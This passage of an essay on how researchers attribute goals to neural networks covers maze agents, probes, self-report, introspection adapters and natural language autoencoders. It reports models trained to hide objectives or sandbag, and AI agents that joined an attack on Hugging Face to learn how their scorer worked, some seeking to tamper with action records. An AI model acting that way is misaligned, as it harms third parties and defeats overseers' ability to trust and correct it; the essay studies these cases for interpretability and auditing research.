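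$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/n},$$

where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the agent takes the $i$th step of the path, and the root stops long paths from scoring lower just for being long. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the square worked better still, so the network must have cheese-tracking parts that they hadn't found. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to send the agent to by any of these methods.

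Another kind of edit adds or subtracts a whole pattern of activations. The researchers computed a "cheese vector" by running the network on a maze with and without its cheese and taking the difference:

$$v = A(\text{maze with cheese}) - A(\text{maze without cheese}),$$

where $A$ stands for the activations in all 128 channels. They made a "top-right vector" in a similar way, from mazes whose reachable corners were at different heights.

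| Change to the activations | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Much less likely to go to the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No more likely to go to the cheese |
| Add the top-right vector | More likely to go to the corner |
| Subtract the top-right vector | No less likely to go to the corner |

### Noticing the cheese and wanting it

Mini and colleagues call the 11 channels representations of a goal, but they found that the agent often ignored the cheese while these channels were tracking it. When they copied in activations from a maze with cheese near the usual corner, the agent went to where that cheese would have been. When the copied activations put the cheese far from the corner, the agent ignored it. The label "tracks the cheese" is correct in both cases, so we can't use it to predict whether the agent will pursue the cheese or ignore it.

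Features of the maze were more informative about which goal the agent would pursue. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model using three distances between the cheese, the decision square and the corner region was right 82.4% of the time, with over a third fewer errors. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese helped predict the choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps to it. They conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it, and that the network has several goals that depend on context.

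That is a reasonable description, but others also fit. The agent may want only to get to the corner, and pick up cheese when it happens to be close. Or it may want only cheese, and rely on the cheese's usual place more than on its own map unless the cheese is very near. All three descriptions imply that the network tracks the cheese, so knowing only that the 11 channels do this isn't enough to choose between them.

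The edit to channel 55 doesn't settle the matter either, because it seems to change where the network represents the cheese as being. Some alignment researchers have suggested that a system's goal is the smallest part one would have to change to make it pursue something else just as capably. By this standard, a single activation looks like a goal, but telling our shopper that the milk is now by the tills also sends her to a different place, and she still wants milk. Mini and colleagues say that subtracting the cheese vector is often equivalent to stopping the network from perceiving the cheese at its location. This would also explain why adding the vector had no effect, since the agent already perceived the cheese. If the vector carried a desire for cheese, one would expect adding it to make the agent keener.

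A map of the cheese is therefore closer to indicative content, which gives information, than to the imperative content that a goal requires. A later part of the network has to turn the map into movement. How that part would respond to other maps is a question about dispositions, which the researchers answered by watching the agent in new mazes.

They also needed new mazes to justify the label. Most of the cheese locations they used to identify and test the 11 channels were outside the training distribution. Training mazes alone would have given them a little evidence, since the cheese moved around within its 5-by-5 region. But the maze is 25 squares across and each channel's map is only 16 points across, so the region covers about three points in each direction. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent whose cheese was always in the exact corner. For that network, no training maze could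 have shown whether a channel tracked the cheese or the corner.

### Looking for goals in newer systems

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for goals in OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B. They gave the model a text map of a grid and told it to move to the goal square, one step at a time. Probes trained on the model's activations recovered a coarse map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal square, and some of the model's planned moves. The activations held more about the map and the longer plan before the model reasoned in writing about its next move, and more about the next step afterwards.

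The model's instructions specified its goal, so it didn't have to learn the goal from ambiguous rewards. Finding the goal square in its activations therefore shows that the model keeps track of the goal it was given, but not what a network would aim for if two objectives had fitted its training equally well.

Some of the behavioural tests come closer to this. The researchers rotated, reflected and transposed the grids, and exchanged the start and the goal, which would have exposed a model that only favoured moving in one direction. The model's performance did not differ significantly. They also added a key to some grids. When the model needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When two equally short paths led to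 the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

The grid without a door is a distinguishing case for "get to the goal" and "get the key, then get to the goal", because the two call for different actions there. The result is evidence that keys attract the model, perhaps because keys are usually worth having in the games and stories it has read. But this evidence comes from where the model went, not from the probes described above. Those probes looked for the agent, the goal square and the planned moves, and their labels could all be correct even if keys attract the model.

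A goal may be easier to read from a system that people designed to be readable. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a method for training a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the input that ends in an action. In one example, the tree controlled an agent that had to reach a goal square without stepping in lava, and neither the goal nor the lava moved during training. Before testing the agent, the researchers could see from the tree that it would fail if either moved. The tests confirmed this, and training with varied positions solved the problem.

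A reader can use such a tree to work out how the agent would respond to any distinguishing case without running it, which she couldn't do with only a label on a channel. But this is again information about how the agent is disposed to act. In this example, the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, but under Shah and colleagues' definition it may be a capability failure, because an agent that gets stuck isn't competently pursuing a different goal.

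Other researchers do without labels on internal states. To find out whether their maze agents' low rewards came from pursuing the proxy or from incompetence, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored the agents on the proxy in distinguishing levels. In the game with keys and chests, the proxy was hard to define exactly, so they counted keys. Those levels had at most three chests within reach, and a mouse carrying more than three keys was probably collecting them for no good reason. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attempt to predict what an agent will pursue in new environments from its training history and its behaviour in familiar ones. Its agents learn to pursue one object, or first one and then another.

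In these studies, researchers mostly distinguish between two possible goals by testing behaviour. Examining a network's internals has mainly shown what information the network encodes about its surroundings.

### Is the label wrong, or the network?

A mismatch between label and activity is hard to interpret even for a state that only informs. In the dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen describe an image network whose state for horses also becomes active for a cow at night. This raises the disjunction problem again. A researcher who relies on correlation will conclude that the state means "horse or cow at night", or that it has several unrelated meanings, when the network may have mistaken the cow for a horse.

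Wentworth and Petersen suggest asking what training optimised the state to do, as teleosemantics does for brains. Researchers would then need to study the training pressures as well as the finished network. Wentworth says this approach can deal with mistakes, which correlation can't, but doesn't claim that it is the right account.

One reader replied that nobody's ancestors may ever have met a cow at night, in which case selection never discouraged mistaking one for a horse. Similarly, CoinRun training never discouraged a state from responding to the wall when the coin was elsewhere. The reader wondered whether future selection could explain why the response is a mistake. On that view, if someone is later corrected for taking a cow to be a horse, her horse state was malfunctioning. Like other appeals to the future, this doesn't help with a frozen network, which never gets corrected.

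Another reader objected that the network's predictions are enough to settle what its state means, without asking what the state was for. If the network takes the cow for a horse and so predicts that a torch will reveal a horse's brown coat, it is wrong in the ordinary sense. If it assigns equal probability to brown fur and black and white patches, then "horse or cow at night" accurately describes what the state means. A different commenter treated labels similarly, saying that calling a feature "about the Golden Gate Bridge" is shorthand for what researchers expect to happen if they switch it off or turn it up.

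I find this convincing for states that carry information, but it is harder to apply to goals. A failed prediction shows that the state behind it was wrong, whereas an agent's failure to get something doesn't show whether the agent wanted it. We can still treat a goal label as shorthand for our own predictions about the agent. "Its goal is the coin" then means, among other things, that the agent will turn aside for a coin halfway along the level. But the label is then correct only if the agent would behave as predicted, and a researcher who chose it using only training levels hasn't yet checked the predictions that matter.

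The measuring tool may also be at fault. If a supposed cat detector responds to a raccoon, the network may be misclassifying the raccoon, or the method may have picked out slightly the wrong pattern of activations. Or that part of the network may easily make mistakes that a later part corrects. Probes for whether a language model believes a statement have had similar problems. According to Williams and colleagues, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found that early probes didn't generalize well, which led other researchers to build better sets of statements and test their results by intervention.

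### Three conditions, and a choice of task

Harding has proposed three conditions that a pattern of activations must meet to represent something. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses all three, which can be put as follows:

1. *Information:* the pattern carries information about the thing.
2. *Use:* the system uses that information to perform its task.
3. *Misrepresentation:* it must be possible for the pattern to represent the thing wrongly.

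*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies them to a small network that compares its inputs. One part of the network normally carries information about whether two faces have the same expression, which the network needs to answer correctly. In a faulty version, this part treats two different expressions as the same, and the network answers incorrectly. It is natural to say that the part has misrepresented the faces and that this helps explain the error.

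The cheese channels seem to meet all three conditions. They carry information about where the cheese is, the swaps show that the network uses it, and the edited map in channel 55 sends the agent to a place with no cheese. Chalmers sees the third condition more as a test for a theory of content than as something that fixes the content, and *Representation in large language models* rejects it as a condition because representing or misrepresenting something explains nothing on its own. The maze study supports this point, since the network represented the cheese correctly both when it went to it and when it didn't.

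The conditions are useful for rejecting labels. For example, a state that carries information about the coin but has no effect on the agent fails the second condition. However, a state in the CoinRun network can meet all three conditions for both the coin and the wall. In training, it carries the same information about both, and the network uses that information to earn its reward. If the coin is then placed halfway through a level, a state that responds to the wall is wrong if we label it "coin" but correct if we label it "wall".

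Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, show why a description of the task often settles what something represents. Some electric sockets look like faces, and an area of the brain might respond to them exactly as it does to faces. If representing means carrying information, the area represents "face or face-like object" and is never wrong. If we add that its task is to identify other people, it misrepresents the socket as a face. Baker and colleagues note that what is represented depends heavily on how we describe the task. A rat in a maze may be navigating the maze or looking for food, and different information is useful for each.

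We have independent evidence about a face area's task, because we know a good deal about why animals need to recognise each other. But the CoinRun agent's task is what we are trying to find out. Its internal states count as wrong in the test levels if we say its task is to reach the coin, and as right if we say its task is to reach the end. So a researcher who uses the task to choose between the labels has already decided which goal the agent has.

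### From concepts to goals

Chalmers distinguishes finding out which *concepts* are active in a system from finding out its *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that something is true or wanting it to be. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If it represents that there has been an earthquake, it matters a great deal whether it believes this or is aiming for it. Chalmers would like researchers to build a "thought logger" that lists a system's goals and judgements as it works, but thinks this will probably take decades.

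Much current interpretability work identifies concepts. One popular method, the *sparse autoencoder*, rewrites a network's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers at Anthropic used it on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they turned it up, the model constantly brought up the bridge. Chalmers points out that other bridges could also activate this feature. He also discusses a feature labeled "sycophancy", which was active when the model was flattering someone. People can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the label may describe the model's behavior rather than a concept it represents. Similarly, a feature that was active whenever the CoinRun agent ran toward the end of a level could track the running rather than represent a goal.

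Chalmers doubts that probing extends to goals in any obvious way. To train a probe for a fact about the world, researchers need examples where they know whether the fact holds, and they can see where the cheese is by looking at the maze. To train a probe for goals, they would need examples where they already knew the network's goal. They could get some from mazes where its behaviour makes the goal clear, such as those where the agent walks past the cheese to the corner. But in those mazes the possible goals lead to different behaviour, and a probe trained on them might fail in a new kind of maze.

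Externalism creates a further problem because the networks in our two CoinRun laboratories are identical, so any method that examines only their weights and activations must give both the same label. That label can't be right for both if one network's goal is about coins and the other's is about the end of the level. Chalmers suggests that a thought logger could also use facts about the system's surroundings, or it could record only narrow content. A description can often express narrow content. Instead of "water", we can say "the clear liquid around here", which is true of what both Putnam's Earth speaker and his twin are talking about. The corresponding description in CoinRun might be "the thing at the end that finishes the level". It fits both networks well in training, but we can't use it to predict where either will go when the coin is halfway along the level.

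### When neither label fits

People chose both of the labels compared so far. Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that an AI system could represent things we have no words for. They imagine asking a system why people in some community are dying younger. It searches medical records, weather data, traffic and much else, and picks out a factor that certain hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure have in common. The factor could be a disease we already know, one we haven't discovered, or something that cuts across all our categories, so that we would hardly know what to look for.

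A system's use of our words also doesn't show that it means what we mean by them. Cappelen and Dever think that a language model could in principle produce English sentences whose content no English speaker could express. They don't claim that any existing model does this, and they do think there are limits on what content we can attribute to a system. In their view, someone who claims that the crystals in a pet rock mean "it's snowing" has to explain how the crystals' having that content could do what content normally does, such as help us make sense of how a system acts.

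They suggest two ways to handle alien content. In *bridging*, we find a content of our own that is similar enough to the alien one or overlaps with it. In *integration*, we add the alien content to our own language, for example by coining the word "gloobish" for whatever the system is sorting things by. This is easy if "gloobish" just means "whatever makes the system's red light flash", but then we have learned nothing about gloobish things. To give the word the same content as the system's states, we would have to know what gives those states their content.

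The CoinRun agent's target could be slightly alien in this sense. Perhaps its network responds to a tall edge with clear ground in front of it, or to some unnamed mixture of texture and distance. "Coin" and "wall" would then both be bridges. Mini and colleagues' label "cheese channels" may be another, since swapping those channels made some difference even when the cheese was in the same place.

An approximate label is good enough for most purposes, but we judge how similar two contents are by the cases we know. A correspondence between them that holds in every training level can fail in a new one, where engineers most need the label to be right. Cappelen and Dever make a related point about Asimov's fictional law that no robot may harm a human being. We can give a system this rule only if it has our concept of harm or a suitably related one. They suggest checking whether facts about human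 flourishing help determine what the system's concept is about.

Alien content also matters for the dispute about indeterminacy, because a network's goal could be settled even if researchers test a state thoroughly and find that neither "coin" nor "wall" fits. The state could have a definite content that they can't put into words, just as "bird" and "aeroplane" would both be wrong labels for the concepts of a creature that sorts flying things by how they sound.

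## Can a model's own statement say which goal it has?

The CoinRun agent can only press keys, so it can't answer questions about its goal. But engineers could train a language model to play the same levels, with the coin always at the end, and, before moving any coins, ask it what it is trying to reach. Suppose it answers, "The coin." People can usually say what they want without first observing their own behaviour. If the model has similar access to its own states, its answer might reveal which goal it has, even though its behaviour in training fits more than one.

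Externalism makes such access puzzling even in people. If what someone thinks depends partly on her surroundings or her past, it seems she would have to investigate those before knowing what she thinks. Supporters of the historical view can't easily avoid the puzzle, because theories of content such as Dretske's and Millikan's more or less entail externalism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge*.

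### Knowing one's thoughts without knowing one's planet

The standard reply comes from Tyler Burge's "Individualism and Self-Knowledge" (1988). *Burge on ‘basic self-knowledge’* (2004) explains that Burge based his account on Descartes's *cogito*, the thought "I am now thinking", which nobody can think falsely. Burge extended this to fuller thoughts, such as "I think, with this very thought, that water is wet". Thinking this includes thinking that water is wet, so the whole thought is true whenever someone thinks it.

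Such a thought can't be wrong about its own content either. The Earth speaker's thought about water concerns H2O because of his surroundings. His thought *about* that thought contains it, so the same surroundings determine the content of both. His duplicate on Twin Earth correctly attributes to himself a thought about XYZ. On Burge's account, each man can know what he is thinking even though he couldn't tell his own thought from the other's by reflection.

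This account's drawback becomes clearer when someone's surroundings change. *Externalism and Slow Switching* (PhilPapers) describes the usual example, in which Oscar moves from Earth to Twin Earth without knowing it. At first his word "water" still refers to H2O. Externalists often say that over time it comes to refer to XYZ, although Oscar notices no change.

In *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, Richardson credits Burge with such cases and Boghossian (1989) with an argument from memory based on them. Suppose someone later tells Oscar about the switch and asks which liquid he was thinking about on a certain day. Oscar can't say, even though he has forgotten nothing, so Boghossian argues that he didn't know at the time either. *The Epistemological Bases of the Slow Switching Argument* (2012) concerns a related argument that Oscar can't know by reflection that he is thinking about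 water, because he can't rule out by reflection that he is on Twin Earth thinking about the other liquid.

A defender of Burge can answer that a thought that can't be false needs no such check. Even so, Oscar couldn't use his knowledge of what he thinks to settle an argument about which of the two liquids he is thinking about.

A network could go through a slow switch too. Suppose our talking player starts training in the first CoinRun laboratory, which rewards touching the coin, and continues in the second, which rewards reaching the end of the level. Its weights change exactly as they would have if it had stayed in the first. On some historical theories, its goal gradually changes from touching the coin to reaching the end of the level. When asked for its goal, it still answers "the coin", because the move made no difference to anything inside it.

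Burge's reply also works less well for wanting than for thinking. "I think, with this very thought, that water is wet" makes itself true, but "I want, with this very thought, to reach the coin" doesn't, since anyone can think it without wanting the coin. A statement about a goal is reliable only if something connects it with the state that steers the model.

### Two ways to end up saying "the coin"

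The goal state itself may produce the answer. The state that steers the player towards an outcome would then also affect the words it produces, and the answer would get its content from that state. If training settled the state's content as the coin, the answer is about the coin too. But if the state's content is open between the coin and the wall, the answer is open in the same way, because its only link to either of them is through the state.

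The model's answer may instead come from documents it was trained on. These could include a description of what the designers wanted, as in model spec midtraining, or just a lot of text about games in which players collect coins. The model could then answer "the coin" as it would answer a quiz question, and would give that answer whichever goal it had. The dispatch models that quoted the charter and then hired the cheapest crew may have been doing something like this.

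These two routes can be hard to tell apart because the same documents may influence both a model's statements and its choices. One of the cheese models might report that it values affordability and then choose the cheaper painting. Its report would be accurate, but that wouldn't show that the report depended on whatever state produced the choice.

The public meaning of "coin" doesn't settle which goal the model has. English speakers use the word for coins and not for walls, so if the model counts as speaking English, "My goal is the coin" is a claim about coins. But the content of the goal may still be open. If it is, the sentence is neither true nor false under the supervaluation rule, even though English speakers would understand it.

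So on either route, we can't learn which goal the model has just from its use of the word. We need to know what else would have been different if it had given another answer, which researchers can investigate by experiment.

### Training a model to describe itself

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained language models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained on the same data could predict it. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. If the models had relied only on the training data, both should have predicted equally well, so the researchers conclude that models have some privileged access to facts about themselves.

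Betley and colleagues argue in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) that language models are also aware of behaviours they have learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, cite both papers as evidence of privileged access, but note that current models often describe themselves unreliably. They tried to make these self-descriptions more reliable through training.

They began with a language model $M$ and fine-tuned nearly 700 copies of it, each with a known behaviour, such as always choosing the cheapest home or mentioning tidal pools in any context. Then they trained an *introspection adapter*, a small set of extra weights $A$ that they could add to any copy. Training minimised

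$$-\log p_{M\oplus\Delta_i\oplus A}(y\mid x),$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change that gave copy $i$ its behaviour, $x$ is a general question such as whether the model does anything unusual, and $y$ is a first-person description of the behaviour. A second stage of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones. The researchers then added the adapter to models with behaviours it had not learned to describe.

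| Models | Result with the adapter |
|---|---|
| 56 models trained to hide a behaviour and deny it | An auditing agent found the behaviour 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool |
| 9 models trained to comply with encrypted harmful requests | One of five guesses was right in 57.8% of runs |
| 2 models that deliberately underperform on tests | 33.0% of answers described some such behaviour, against 15.8% for comparable models without it |
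| 2 models whose behaviour was there before the adapter's training | 8% and 10% of answers described it, against 22% and 26% when the behaviour came later |

The first figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the models' own statements, because the auditing agent could also chat with each model and had ten guesses. But the adapter produced at least some correct descriptions for 50 of the 56 models. The researchers could check these results because they knew which behaviours they had put in.

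The models given encrypted requests admitted that they would comply with harmful requests, but never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages, which the models never had to produce. So a model can describe its behavior but leave out the condition that triggers it. When a network's goal is ambiguous, that condition may be what we need to know. For example, "I run to the right" is a fair description of the CoinRun agent, but we can't tell from it whether the agent would stop for a coin.

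The wording of the descriptions causes another difficulty. Suppose the cheapest home was also the smallest in every example used to train one copy. The researchers would still teach the adapter that this copy "always chooses the cheapest home", because that is what they intended. An adapter trained on many such copies could score well by learning which of two descriptions people tend to give. It would then name the intended objective regardless of the model's goal.

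*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes a method with a similar limit. Its "explainer" models are trained on answers from a separate procedure, such as running a network on many inputs to find which ones activate a certain direction. On the CoinRun training levels, this procedure couldn't separate the coin from the wall any better than a probe can, and a model trained on its answers would have the same problem.

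### A model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025) built a language model with a hidden objective so that researchers could practise finding it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5, whose objective concerns reward models, the networks that score a language model's replies during training.

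The model was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 preferences supposedly common to all reward models, from liking recipes with chocolate to disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

This later training fits two explanations equally well: the model might have acquired 47 habits, or it might want to do whatever reward models like. The five preferences left out of this training can help tell these apart, since a model that wants to do what reward models like has a reason to act on those five too. The evidence would still be imperfect, because the documents described all 52 preferences and could have taught the model some habits directly.

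Shenoy and colleagues tried their adapter on a replica based on Llama 3.3 70B. The replica's answers to 100 general questions included admissions to 16 of the 52 behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. One of the 16 was a behaviour that the later training had not directly taught. None of the answers stated that the replica was trying to get high scores from a reward model.

The evidence doesn't show that the replica had only a collection of habits, because the adapter had learned from models with one behaviour each and had not been trained to describe a purpose behind many behaviours. The one untaught behaviour doesn't show that the replica had such a purpose either, since the replica could have learned about that behaviour from the documents.

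### Translating activations into text

A model's answer to a question may be a guess or a lie. Even an honest model can use the conversation to work out an answer it hadn't considered before someone asked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore developed the *natural language autoencoder*, which translates a model's activations into text without asking the model anything.

It uses two modified copies of the model. The *verbalizer* turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$ in English, and the *reconstructor*, $AR$, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training the two together reduces the average squared error,

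$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-AR(z)\rVert^2.$$

The formula does not require $z$ to be readable. To keep it in ordinary English, the researchers first train both copies on summaries of text, then penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. The finished system recovers about 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this kind of training rewards descriptions for *identifying* an activation, whether or not they correctly explain what it does. Suppose that in CoinRun, one activation occurs whenever the end of a level, with its coin and wall, comes into view. "Coin ahead" and "wall ahead" would identify this activation equally well, as long as the reconstructor had learned to reconstruct the activation from whichever phrase the verbalizer used. Which phrase the verbalizer used might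 depend on the style of the summaries it had started from.

The descriptions also contain many false claims, and further training didn't make them less frequent. Given a passage about a royal dynasty, for example, the verbalizer may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Researchers can catch such mistakes by rereading the passage, but they have no comparable way to check a claim about the model's goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in general themes and in claims that recur at several points in a text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found ways to reduce the number of false claims. They also found that training improved the method on all the auditing tasks at first, but that long training can make it worse at some of them.

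Researchers can test a description against behaviour by editing it, turning the original and edited versions back into activations, and adding the difference to the model's own activations. In one experiment, the model was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, led the model to write a line about a mouse roughly half the time.

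In another experiment, the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line of code in the prompt rewarded even ones. The model nearly always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions and adjusted the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they made a random change.

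Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures what the model believes about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the result shows only that the state affects the choice. The state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards a certain output, and all of these would respond to the edit the same way. I think they are right that this test can't separate those possibilities. Still, it establishes more than a matching description would, because the edited description led to a correct prediction of what the model would do.

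The same disagreement arises over whether models know they are being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested such awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of these the model never mentioned it in writing. The figure fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that tracked only how artificial a prompt looked would behave the same way.

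Some methods that put activations into words face a simpler objection, which *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls text inversion. A model that has learned to predict the words around an activation may just be rewriting the text without using the activation. One safeguard is to compare copies of a model that learned different things but receive the same user message. The paper uses copies that learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. If the descriptions of two copies' activations differ for the same message, the difference must come from the activations.

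Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had AI agents use their tool to audit the model that had the hidden objective. The tool let the agents find the root cause of the model's behaviour without seeing any of its training data. Some descriptions named the Oxford study.

The researchers, though, used "finding the root cause" to mean establishing that the model *knows* its habits are documented biases of reward models. A model could know this and still have only the habits, as a smoker may know which advertisements got her started. The findings also depended on how deep in the network the researchers looked. Descriptions of activations from just before the middle mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual biases. A researcher who had examined only the later activations might well have concluded that the model just liked chocolate in recipes.

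### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

The same questions arise when we attribute a goal to a deployed system outside a designed experiment. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent had a computer security task and had to submit a secret piece of text to show that it had succeeded. Many of the tasks could not be completed in the permitted way. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two members of the research organisation METR and a colleague from Redwood Research tried to work out what goals the agents had.

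The agents might have been looking for answers to their tasks or for information about how the automated scorer worked. Either aim would have given them a reason to look for private data at Hugging Face, so their joining the attack doesn't show which aim they had. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand the scorer.

Part of the evidence is that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check their method and fail them if it was illegitimate. This belief gave an agent that wanted to pass a reason to find out more about the scorer, whereas an agent that wanted only the answers could have stopped once it had a way to produce them.

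The rest comes from the agents' written reasoning. METR had other AI agents label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive in the written reasoning | Any mention, out of 100 | Primary motive |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 | About 60% |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 | About 30% |

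The first column hardly distinguishes the two motives, so the conclusion rests more on the second, and on the fact that the agents could already produce answers. METR warns that it didn't have time to check the labels in detail. It also considers the two motives often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want records of earlier attempts to see how the scorer had treated them. Another problem is that the AI agents that did the labelling often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about.

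Written reasoning is a different kind of self-report from an answer to a question, because the agents produced it while deciding what to do. Many of them were interested in tampering with the record of their actions but didn't seem interested in altering the record of their reasoning. This is some evidence that they weren't writing their reasoning to mislead a reader, though METR doesn't know why they ignored that record.

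Even if METR is right, the agents presumably wanted to understand the scorer as a means to something else. Many agents wanted to pass their own tasks, but some risked failing them to get information that would help other agents. METR also labeled 21 of the 100 agents as giving reasons such as helping their peers. So it remains unclear how much the agents wanted to pass and how much they wanted the group to succeed.

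OpenAI had deactivated the main model, so the investigators couldn't question it further about this. They also couldn't test which of the two motives it had by offering it a choice between a file of answers and a description of the scorer.

### Ask first, then move the coin

A better test of self-report would ask the model before anyone knows what it will do:

1. Train many copies of a model on examples in which two goals always call for the same behaviour.
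2. Freeze each copy, describe a distinguishing case to it, and ask what it would do there. Separately, ask what its goal is.
3. Run the case and compare what each copy does with what it said.

The copies need to differ in what they do. If 90% of them stop at a halfway coin, a model that always says "I'd stop at the coin" will be right 90% of the time without knowing anything about itself. To see whether a copy's statement tells us anything about that copy, we can calculate

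$$\frac{P(\text{says wall}\mid\text{goes to wall})}{P(\text{says wall}\mid\text{goes to coin})}.$$

Suppose "I'd run to the wall" was the answer of 80% of the copies that run to the wall and 20% of those that stop at the coin. The ratio of these percentages is 4, so hearing that answer should multiply our odds that the copy will run to the wall by 4. If all the copies base their answers on the same documents, regardless of what they are disposed to do, the ratio is 1 and the answer should not change our odds.

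None of these experiments does all of this. Binder and colleagues come closest, since they checked models' predictions about their own behaviour, but they wanted to find out whether models can learn about themselves by introspection, not which of two goals a model had learned. Shenoy and colleagues checked descriptions against behaviours they had implanted. The audits of the model with the hidden objective were searches for a cause the researchers already knew.

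The dispatch models would suit part of the test. One model kept to the charter after purely ambiguous fine-tuning. If it had predicted this, we couldn't tell whether it was repeating the documents or describing its own disposition. Another model was given the same documents, but its fine-tuning included a few conflicting examples, and it rarely followed the charter. If that model predicted that it would follow the charter, the prediction would probably come from the documents. If it predicted that it would usually hire the cheapest crew, that would suggest it had some access to what fine-tuning had changed.

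Researchers would need to word the questions carefully. Asking a dispatch model which crew it would choose, with every detail of the assignment, is practically the same as giving it the assignment. Its answer would then be an instance of the behaviour, so it would be no surprise if it matched the model's actual choice. It would be better to ask about some property of the choice, such as whether the chosen crew would be the cheapest. Questions that name a goal can also suggest an answer to the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that when they trained models to answer questions about activations, simple changes in wording shifted the scores by up to ten percentage points.

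A correct prediction would still leave the philosophical dispute partly open. Suppose our talking player says that it would run past a coin placed halfway through the level, and then does so. A dispositionalist can say that the player knows the disposition that makes the wall, or moving right, its goal. Someone who thinks the goal is indeterminate can agree that the player knows what it would do, but deny that there is any further fact about its goal to know. If the player also says that its goal is the coin, a supporter of the historical view can hold that both statements are true, because a player can know that it would miss what it is trying to reach.
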